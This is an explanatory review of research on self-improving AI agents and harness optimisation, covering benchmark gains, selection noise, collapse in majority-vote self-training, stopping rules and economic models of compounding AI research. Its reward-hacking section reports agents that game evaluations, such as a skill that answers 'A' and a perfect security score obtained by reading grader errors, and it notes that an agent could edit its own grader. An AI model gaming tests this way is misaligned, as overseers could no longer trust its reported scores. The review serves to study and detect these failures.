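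*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits itself in this way. It tests each rewrite on a benchmark, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite will help. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive of versions. That agent reads its own test logs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The system is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

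| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Polyglot is a set of coding tasks in several programming languages. The version without an archive barely improved, because one bad edit harmed everything built on it. It is a weak comparison, though, because it kept the latest agent even when the score had fallen. The version that always edited the best agent, a fairer comparison, finished 8 to 10 points behind the full system. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the final winner's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, in rounds 4 and 56.

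Having the original agent make every edit lowered scores by 10 to 11 points, and gains tapered off sooner. Self-modification also seems to have made the edits more reliable. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made the edits.

These differences are probably not noise. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, though the weaker versions may vary more. But the Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks that the loop also used to select agents. On the full benchmark, the best agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 on the 50 tasks.

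The improvements did not always carry over to other models. The final harness developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 59.5%, from 19.0% with the original harness. But the harness developed on Polyglot with o3-mini added only about one point to either Claude model's score.

*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that also keeps earlier versions and chooses which to develop next. With 15 new harnesses per benchmark, it averaged 69.5% on held-out tests across six benchmarks. The starting harnesses averaged 58.6%, and Meta-Harness, an optimiser that doesn't keep a tree of versions, reached 65.5% with the same number of candidates. The HarnessFlow optimiser also had a library of ready-made components, which may explain part of the difference.

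HarnessFlow's gains slowed early. The best validation score averaged 71.5% after three candidates and 74.2% after 15, so the last 12 candidates each added less than a quarter of a point on average. But on four of the six benchmarks, the winning harness appeared in round 10 or later and came from an older version rather than the one just before it.

### More attempts inside the harness

Some features that the Darwin Gödel Machine added, such as a tool that edits a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, make each attempt better. Others make the agent attempt each task several times and have a model pick the best result. This uses more compute per task, and the original agent might also have scored higher with several attempts, so the equal-compute control matters here too. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which harness evolution did not reliably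 beat parallel attempts or repeated revision on equal budgets.

The control needs two budgets, one for running the finished harness on a task and one for the search that finds it. A company that will run an agent a million times can afford an expensive search, but it pays for any extra attempts inside the harness on every run.

### HarnessOpt-Bench

Most studies of harness optimisation use their own starting harnesses, budgets and tests, which makes their gains hard to compare. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) gave the same job to five models: Kimi K3, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Sol). Each model worked as an optimiser in three coding harnesses on four tasks, with three runs per condition, for a total of 180 runs.

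In each run, the optimiser had to improve a simple harness around a fixed target model. It could read full records of attempts on development tasks but saw only an average score on validation tasks. A separate server then scored the final harness on test tasks that the optimiser had never seen. The study reports the normalised gain, which is the share of the gap between the starting score and 100% that the optimiser closed.

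The best-ranked setup was Claude Opus 5 working in a coding harness called OpenCode. The final scores below follow from its average gains. The last column gives the best score among five existing harnesses that the researchers ran unmodified on the same tasks.

| Task | Starting score | Share of gap closed | Final score | Best existing harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about business documents) | 34% | 63% | 76% | 73% |
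| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) | 46% | 55% | 76% | 70% |
| GAIA (multi-step questions for an assistant) | 0% | 41% | 41% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 24% | 28% | 45% | 61% |

The large gains on the first two tasks brought a basic harness to about the level of the best existing one, or slightly above it. On the other two tasks, the optimised harness scored below the best existing one. The Terminal-Bench comparison is uncertain because the best existing harness there, OpenCode, scored only 38% when the study used it as a starting point.

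In one run by Opus 5 on OfficeQA, part of the gain probably came from extra attempts, not from a better way of doing the task. The first new version ran three attempts in parallel and merged the answers. Later versions repaired faulty tool calls and added notes on how to read the tables. The last three changes raised the number of attempts to four, five and then six.

Stronger starting harnesses gained much less than weaker ones. Ursekar and colleagues ran all the optimisers from three starting harnesses on two of the tasks, with 45 runs for each harness.

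| Task | Starting harness | Starting score | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Non-working stub | 0% | 31% |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5% | 16% |
| GAIA | Working research agent | 59.6% | 2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Non-working stub | 0% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 24.1% | 13% |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 2% |

The ceiling at 100% doesn't explain this pattern, because the normalised gain already allows for it. From the strongest starting points, the average improvement was only about one percentage point, even though 40 to 62 points remained to be gained. A loop that improves its own harness moves down this table as it succeeds, so its gains should shrink even if the optimiser stays equally good. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent may find it easier to extend a harness it wrote itself.

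The researchers also ran all 180 final harnesses with two other target models per task. On OfficeQA, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, every harness kept only part of its gain with the other models. GAIA was an exception because its stub didn't work with any model, so any working harness was an improvement. Validation scores also tended to be too high. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score from the search.

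Opus 5 ranked above every other model, and GPT-5.6 Terra ranked below every other model. Three runs per condition were too few to rank the middle three models against each other. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than earlier models in their families. Over five releases in eight months, the correlation between release order and gain was 0.90 to 1.00. Better models are therefore better at improving harnesses, although those models came from human work and company research, not from the harness loop.

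Optimisers that edited more parts of the harness tended to gain more. Those that spent more of their actions reading test results tended to gain less, and optimisers requested a full record of an attempt in only 7 of the 180 runs. Neither correlation shows cause and effect. Weaker optimisers may read more because they are stuck, and short summaries of each failure may have been enough for these tasks.

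### Solving the same tasks more often

Like reinforcement learning, a better harness can raise an agent's score without enabling it to solve any new tasks. Kim and colleagues tested for this by running each harness up to 64 or 128 times per task. Claude Opus 5 wrote the new harnesses, and the models that used them stayed fixed.

On LawBench, where the model has to name the criminal charges in a case, a 20-billion-parameter model in the optimised harness beat a 120-billion-parameter model in the original harness by 16 points at pass@1. The larger model caught up at 11 attempts, and at pass@64 it led by 60% to 56%.

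The new harness raised the small model's score by 25 points at pass@1 but only 3 at pass@64. With the old harness, the model solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once in 64 attempts. With the new one, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. The 49 cases solved with both harnesses accounted for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1, so most of the improvement came from eliciting abilities the model already had.

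HotpotQA asks questions whose answers require facts from more than one article. On its hard questions, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 70.7% within 128 attempts in the original harness, and 70.7% and 73.2% in two optimised ones. These percentages imply 41 hard questions, so the better optimised harness solved one more than the original. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 78.0% in the original harness. When the researchers reran the optimisation with more hard questions, the single-attempt success rate on those questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share solved within 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%.

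The harness can produce expansion by giving the model information it couldn't reach before. One HotpotQA question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched twice with much the same query and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The new harness used the result of its first search to write the second query. It found the article 125 times and gave the right answer 122 times.

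AppWorld's simulated apps offer more such opportunities. On the hard tasks, pass@128 rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. But the same model reached 92.1% in its original harness when the researchers let it reason for longer.

A harness can also overfit to the tasks used to develop it. The harness from the LawBench experiment switched to a prompt that allowed several answers whenever a task had at least 30 short labels. That prompt suits criminal cases with several charges, but on Banking77, where each customer request has exactly one correct label, it led the model to give two. Across three new datasets, pass@64 was 6 to 11 points lower than with the original harness.

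Users benefit when an agent fixes familiar bugs more reliably, but an agent that learns from its own successes also needs to succeed on tasks it has never solved to keep improving.

### Testing whether the improver has improved

Neither a rising score nor shrinking gains show whether an agent has become better at improving agents. Suppose a coding agent's score rises from 40% to 50% in round 1 and to 56% in round 2. The second gain is smaller, but if the original agent had edited the same 50% version and reached only 54%, the new agent was the better improver.

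The test is to swap the improvers and keep everything else the same. The original agent and the improved agent each receive a copy of the same starting agent, the same tasks and the same budget. Neither may change its own editing procedure during the test. For an improver *I*, a starting agent *A* and *k* attempts, the quantity to compare is

gain(I, A, k) = test score of the best agent that I makes from A in k attempts − test score of A

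If the improved agent produces the larger gain, its earlier progress has made later progress easier. The evaluator then repeats the test with the next generation. If the original improver adds 10 points, its successor 14 and the next one 15, all from the same starting agent, gains have compounded. But each new improver's advantage over the last has fallen from 4 points to 1, so their ability to improve agents may be leveling off. The budget should be measured in tokens or money, as in the equal-compute control.

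The clearest published version of this test is in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The earlier system used a fixed procedure to turn test logs into instructions for the next edit. It also assumed that an agent good at coding tasks would be good at editing its own code, which wouldn't hold if the task were writing poetry. A hyperagent combines the code that solves tasks and the code that edits agents in one program, and can rewrite both.

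The system's first two tasks were predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. During these runs, the improver added a record of each version's scores and a memory for its conclusions. In one note, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

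The researchers then moved parts of these agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. Each combination had 50 attempts to produce a better grader, while the improver stayed fixed. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over five runs.

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Only the code that solves tasks | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
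| Only the improver | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

The improver accounted for almost all of the benefit, and it had learned its methods on different jobs. But the 62-point gain is misleading, because the starting grader scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. Starting with an agent that already worked would have better measured the improver's progress.

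The advantage also mostly disappeared in a longer run. With 200 attempts and improvers free to edit themselves, the system reached 64% when it started from the transferred agents and 61% when it started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred improver reached a good result sooner, but there is little sign that it raised the plateau. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tasks and the rules for choosing which agent to edit all stayed fixed.

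Two other experiments come close to the same test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench, while a run in which the original agent made every edit gained 19. Both had 80 rounds, but the self-modified agents may have used more computation in each. In the two-branch comparison by Tan and colleagues, the rewritten improver added more in every round.

Other successors change the improver in different ways. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants' scores instead of its own. Descendants' scores are closer to what the swap test measures, because an average coder may produce excellent successors. *Harness²* (2026) updates the improver's own harness as it works through a stream of tasks without correct answers. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) uses better harnesses to produce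 better records of work, which can be used to train later models.

*Evo²* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the weights of the model that edits the harness. The model's reward for an edit is the change in the agent's score, so it learns to improve agents rather than to solve their tasks. The same model also diagnoses what went wrong with an edit. In that role, it gets credit for a gain only if the logs show that the new feature ran.

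With a 27-billion-parameter model, their system scored 82.1% on Polyglot, where the best competing method reached 62.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, it led by 48.3% to 41.0%. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of training the improver. The editing procedure also raised a GPT-5 mini agent's score from 24.4% to 48.3% without training any weights, so the procedure probably explains part of the lead. A swap test would give the trained and untrained models the same procedure, starting harness and budget.

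Many reports of self-improving agents leave this comparison out. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 editing the harness around Kimi K3, raising the model's Terminal-Bench score from 69 to 79 of 89 tasks. The essay points out that this result doesn't show whether the new system was any better at finding its next improvement. Given the cost of the first run, a second run with the new system as the improver would have been a cheap way to start testing this.

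## Separating real gains from gains in the score, and deciding when to stop

A loop that keeps whichever version scores best will appear to make progress even if nothing improves. Suppose an optimiser writes 40 versions of the coding agent, each of which would fix 50% of bugs in the long run. The system tests every version on 100 validation tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of 40 independent scores is on average 2.16 standard errors above the mean. The selected version's expected score is therefore about 61%, but that version would still fix an average of 50% of bugs on new tasks.

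For *m* equally good versions with a true success rate of *p*, each tested on *n* tasks, the expected best score is roughly

p + zₘ · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where zₘ is the expected highest value among *m* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions tried | Expected best score on 100 tasks | Expected best score on 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
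| 20 | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| 40 | 60.8% | 53.4% |

The scores in the second column rise quickly and then flatten, much like those of a loop that is really learning and nearing a plateau.

Choosing the highest-scoring version is still worthwhile if the versions' true success rates differ. If those rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the noise, the winner will score about 65% and have a true rate of about 58%, so about half of the apparent gain is real. In practice, versions of one agent tend to fail the same tasks, which makes the winner's score less inflated. An optimiser that reads the failures on the validation tasks can inflate the score again by writing edits that suit only those tasks.

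### When the model's majority answer counts as correct

Training can inflate a score much further than luck can if the model's own answers determine the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key. As in R-Zero, the label for each problem was the model's most common answer, in this case out of 32.

When a model was rewarded for agreement among its own answers to 17,398 competition problems from the DAPO dataset, its accuracy on held-out tests at first rose about as fast as when it was trained with the true answers. Accuracy roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model was answering 1 to every problem, along with incoherent text, and earning a high reward because its answers agreed.

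*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains why agreement grows whether or not the majority is right. In the paper's model of training, each update raises the odds of the majority answer and lowers the odds of all the others. Suppose a language model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30%, and each update doubles the odds of the majority answer. After five updates, it gives the wrong answer 96% of the time and the right one 2%.

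This explanation treats each problem separately, so it doesn't show why the method works at first. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that each update combines many problems. Wrong majority answers push the weights in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancel out, while correct ones push in a shared direction. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority answers for 20 steps. Afterward, the majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 hard held-out problems where it had been wrong before. Training on true answers still worked better, raising majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority answers.

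Errors stop cancelling out when many problems share them. Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the true labels at random, and the expected update still pointed in the right direction. When they instead chose which 20% to flip by answer length, the cosine between the expected update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. Giving the same answer to every problem is also a shared error, which may be why this behavior becomes dominant once it appears.

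The collapse can come early or late. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that only models specialised in mathematics improved with majority voting, and that another model's gains were temporary. The amount of data in a training step varies between studies, so the step counts below are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Model | Training problems | Timing |
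|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Collapse after 500 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | Mathematics | Collapse at about 1,000 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | Collapse by step 200 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Collapse by step 40 |

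The number of training problems also matters. Over 600 steps, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but not on 32 or 128. With so few problems, the model soon gives consistent answers to all of them and has little left to learn, so its general behaviour changes less.

### Signs before the collapse

The most useful warning sign is a widening gap between the reward and true accuracy, as in the self-play experiments by Pu and colleagues. In the run by Wilson and colleagues, this gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15 within 20 steps, although accuracy had not collapsed. When true answers were used as the reward, the gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. Measuring the gap requires some labelled problems.

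A developer without labels can watch how fast the model's answers come to agree with each other. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that, on AIME 2024, agreement among Qwen2.5-7B's answers rose much faster when the model was trained with majority voting than with true labels, without a matching rise in accuracy. Entropy is a less consistent sign. In experiments by He and colleagues, it fell faster than it did with true labels, but in the run by Wilson and colleagues, it rose sharply after step 15.

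Shafayat and colleagues also saw sudden jumps in the reward and in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the original model's. But these jumps came as accuracy fell, so they are more useful for confirming a collapse than for predicting one. A labelled sample of 1% of the training problems was enough to find a stopping point close to peak accuracy.

Other remedies allow training to continue for longer. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented a collapse for three passes through the data. So did taking the majority answers from the original model instead of the one being trained, although Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed labels provide much less of the useful update. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prevented collapse on MATH-500 with a bonus for rare answers, which raised pass@32 but lowered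 pass@1. They also prove that if exploration treats all answers alike, it can keep a correct answer available but can't correct a wrong majority.

### Reward hacking in self-evolving agents

An agent can also learn to exploit a test without any change to its weights. In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) describe how a system called SkillOpt repeatedly rewrote the skill instructions for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Accuracy on LiveMath, a maths benchmark, improved early and then stalled. In round 16, SkillOpt accepted a skill that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning. Accuracy rose sharply because the benchmark's correct answers were unevenly distributed. The validation set had only 18 questions, which made such a shortcut easier to mistake for progress.

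*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a perfect security score that was an artefact. The optimiser could read the grader's raw error messages, and the system accepted any new version that passed at least as many functional tests as the old one. An agent that can write to the grader's files could go further and edit the grader, so the protection for those files must sit outside the code the agent controls.

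Longer optimisation gives an agent more chances to find such flaws. *SpecBench* (2026) describes a study of code-optimising agents in which the rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The rate fell in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), where the first agent in a self-improving line hacked the reward in 55% of 38 held-out tests, a later one in 39%, and a still later one in 32%. That decline amounts to only nine tests. The designers selected agents using a different score from the one each agent optimised, which may have helped reduce the hacking.

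### A procedure for stopping

Most loops run until a fixed budget is gone. In October 2026, Yin and colleagues proposed a procedure that stops a loop when its proposals no longer bring a worthwhile gain, which they set at one percentage point per round.

1. Run the current version and the proposed one on the same validation tasks. Score each task +1 if only the new version solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if the results match.
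2. Start an evidence total at 1 and multiply it, for every task, by 1 + λ(ε − X). Here *X* is the task's score, ε is the worthwhile gain of 0.01, and λ sets how strongly each result counts.
3. Start another total in every round, so that large early gains don't hide a later stall.
4. Stop the loop when any total reaches 20.
5. Find the round in which the largest total began, and return the version that the system held just before it.

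For example, with λ = 0.2 and 200 tasks, a proposal that fixes 4 tasks and breaks 12 multiplies the total by 5.4, while one that fixes 12 and breaks 4 multiplies it by 0.21. The published procedure uses earlier results to adjust λ, up to a maximum of 0.5. At that maximum, about three rounds of identical results on 200 tasks would stop the loop, but with 24 tasks it would take about 25 rounds.

The table shows the results for SkillOpt with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The accuracies come from held-out tests.

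| Benchmark | Stopped at | Tokens saved | Accuracy of returned version | Accuracy after full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Round 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.43% | 82.00% |
| GSM8K | Round 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.40% | 98.20% |
| OfficeQA | Round 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.56% | 33.72% |

On SearchQA, the procedure returned the version from round 1. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but the OfficeQA test is too small to rule out a loss of almost 9 points. On GSM8K, the returned version scored 0.8 to 1.6 points lower with all three models tested, so stopping early probably lowered accuracy slightly there. On LiveMath, the procedure stopped at round 8, well before the "answer A" skill appeared. It had detected that useful gains had ended, but not reward hacking.

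### Why a flat best score doesn't prove a plateau

The best score stays flat whenever the system rejects a proposal, whether the proposal was nearly good enough or much worse. A lucky score can also block real improvements. If the current version has a true success rate of 50% but scored 61% by luck, a new version with a true rate of 58% has about a one-in-four chance of beating that score on 100 tasks.

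Progress can also resume after a pause. On SpreadsheetBench, SkillOpt's validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11. The stopping procedure correctly let that run continue because it uses the results of both accepted and rejected proposals.

However, the procedure assumes that once the expected gain falls below the threshold, it stays there. A loop that stalls for ten rounds and then finds a new approach breaks this assumption, so the procedure may stop it too soon. The statistical guarantee is also modest. If every round still offers a worthwhile gain, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 rounds, only half of a 40-round budget.

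The procedure can also stop a loop that tries risky proposals too early, because it averages over all proposals while the loop keeps only the good ones. Suppose one proposal in ten adds 10 points and the other nine would each lose 2. The average proposal loses 0.8 points, so the procedure would tend to stop the loop, even though the loop gains an average of 1 point per round by rejecting the bad proposals.

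It is therefore safer to pause the loop and save its state after an alarm, so that the developer can try a more sensitive acceptance test, new tasks or more detailed feedback before ending the run.

### Checks before accepting a gain

1. **Run a held-out test.** Freeze the final version first. *Evo-Bench* (2026) starts its held-out evaluation only after this point, returns none of the results to the optimiser, and gives confirmed violations a score of zero. If developers keep choosing versions by their held-out scores, the test becomes another validation set. Detecting a 5-point gain from 50% with 80% power takes about 1,600 tasks if the two versions' results are independent, and fewer if they tend to solve the same tasks.

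2. **Repeat the whole loop.** Retesting the winner doesn't show whether the loop would find another good version. Start again from the original agent with different random seeds, and report every run. With three seeds, He and colleagues found that training on 32 problems never led to collapse and training on 512 always did. In contrast, the early advantage of true answers over majority votes in the study by Wilson and colleagues was smaller than the difference between seeds.

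3. **Test transfer.** Try the new version on related tasks from another source and, if the loop changed the harness, with another model. For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options would expose a skill that always answers "A". A gain that doesn't transfer may still be useful, but only for the tasks and model on which the loop developed it.

4. **Look for regressions on old tasks.** Count the tasks that the old version solved and the new one fails, because a higher average can hide them. Report rare cases separately too. MGH's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from Massachusetts General Hospital, describes an agent that refined its own prompts for finding symptoms in medical records. For a symptom that 3% of patients had, it reached 95% accuracy without detecting a single case. Always answering "no" would have scored 97%. In the same project, an agent that steered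 the loop between rounds made it less stable, while choosing the best past round afterwards prevented such failures.

5. **Read the traces.** Start with the rounds in which the score jumped, and check what the agent did to earn the gain. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads the code of every candidate that passes the tests. If the code exploits the evaluation, the system bars that candidate from producing later versions. The second agent can make mistakes too, so a person should also read a sample of the traces, including some that it approved.

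## Calculating whether improvements will compound

A coding agent that rewrites its own harness usually relies on a model someone else trained. An AI company runs a larger loop, in which researchers train a model and then use it to help develop the next one. Meanwhile, the company also hires staff, buys chips and uses up the easier research ideas. Rising model capability therefore doesn't show that gains compound, because much of the rise may come from hiring and spending. The calculation has to determine whether progress would still speed up if staff and chips were held fixed.

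*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls compounding improvement self-sustaining acceleration. Each improvement may help researchers find the next one, but progress accelerates only if that help outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

### Research that gets harder

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a company needs a third as much compute as it did last year, *A* has tripled. Let *Ȧ* be the rate at which *A* rises, and *L* the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

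Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the rate of improvement, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder, which is easier to see after dividing by *A* to get the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = L^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed staff and β = 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth rate, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

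The exponent 1 − β is the elasticity of *Ȧ* with respect to *A*, written ε(Ȧ, A), which is the percentage change in *Ȧ* caused by a 1% rise in *A*. If it is greater than 1, *Ȧ* rises by a larger percentage than *A*, so the growth rate Ȧ/A goes up. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Studies of AI algorithms also estimate it to be below 1 when they leave out AI's own contribution to research.

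### Adding AI as a research input

Let *C* be the capability of AI systems, which depends on *A* and on training compute. Better algorithms raise *C*, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. If a 1% rise in *A* raises *C* by ε(C, A) per cent, and a 1% rise in *C* raises *Ȧ* by ε(Ȧ, C) per cent, the effect along the whole path is the product of the two elasticities. Adding the direct effect of *A* gives the condition for acceleration:

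ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

Suppose the three elasticities are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. The total is 0.2 + (0.5 × 1.2) = 0.8, and each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.8 − 1), or 0.87. If AI becomes more useful in research and the middle elasticity rises to 0.8, the total is 0.2 + (0.8 × 1.2) = 1.16. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 1.12, with no extra staff or chips.

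To make use of historical data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI labour and the compute used for experiments into one quantity, research effort *R*. They then rearrange the condition:

[ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))] · ε(R, C) · ε(C, A) > 1

The first factor is the return to research, which equals λ/β in the Jones model. When *A* grows at a steady rate, added effort exactly offsets added difficulty, so the return to research equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. The second factor is how much research effort increases as AI improves, and the third is how much AI capability increases as algorithms improve.

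### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. They define *C* as the exponential of the index, so each additional point raises *C* by the same proportion. Across past models, doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points, which makes ε(C, A) about 6.5 if better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

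The remaining factor, ε(R, C), must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research about 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual rise covers a longer period, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Meeting the condition over those 16 points would have taken roughly a twelvefold rise.

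Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only engineers' work, which is part of research effort. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff count for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, it rose 6% per point over the first 12 and 19% per point over the last four. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the response is growing, but they haven't measured it directly.

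The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The table shows the threshold for each of several estimates of that growth rate, assuming research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
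| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, a 9% response would be enough for acceleration. The highest estimate covers every stage of training and the lowest covers only pretraining, so they don't measure quite the same thing.

A separate calculation suggests that the condition is still some way off. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, ε(R, C) equals the share spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a conversion factor from better models to more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put that factor at 0.15 to 0.3. Even with the higher value, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, and with the lower value the whole budget would fall just short. Companies don't publish this share. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for AI coding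 grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have been tiny at the start and may be changing quickly.

### If AI did all the research

If AI did all the research and doubling its efficiency doubled AI labour, the second and third factors would multiply to 1. Progress would then accelerate if λ/β was greater than 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns in this case.

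In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the 90% intervals for two of them include values below 1. Using average values, they calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

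Their average λ is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. This is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With λ = 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

Chan and colleagues also explain why the ratio may be wrong. Computing power grew rapidly over the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to better algorithms may have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

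### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares feedback and difficulty in a single number:

reproduction number = χa/σ

Here *a* is the boost that better AI would give to later research if none of that boost were lost, and χ is the fraction that remains after testing, integration and training the next model. Their product, χ*a*, is the realised feedback. The hardness σ is the rate at which direct research becomes less productive as capability *x* rises.

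When researchers make a small extra gain, they use up some of the easier remaining ideas, which slows later work in proportion to σ. After a delay, the gain also leads to better AI, which speeds up later work in proportion to χa. If the reproduction number is above 1, the speed-up is larger than the slowdown and the extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next, while below 1 it fades. Burtsev measures *x* on a logarithmic scale, so the rate at which *x* rises is a growth rate, and his threshold is based on the same comparison as the one Cunningham and colleagues derived.

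In his main scenarios, *x* is 0 today and 1 at the limit of the current research paradigm, and hardness is 2/(1 − *x*). Realised feedback is fixed at 3 throughout the table.

| Capability *x* | Hardness 2/(1 − x) | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.3 |

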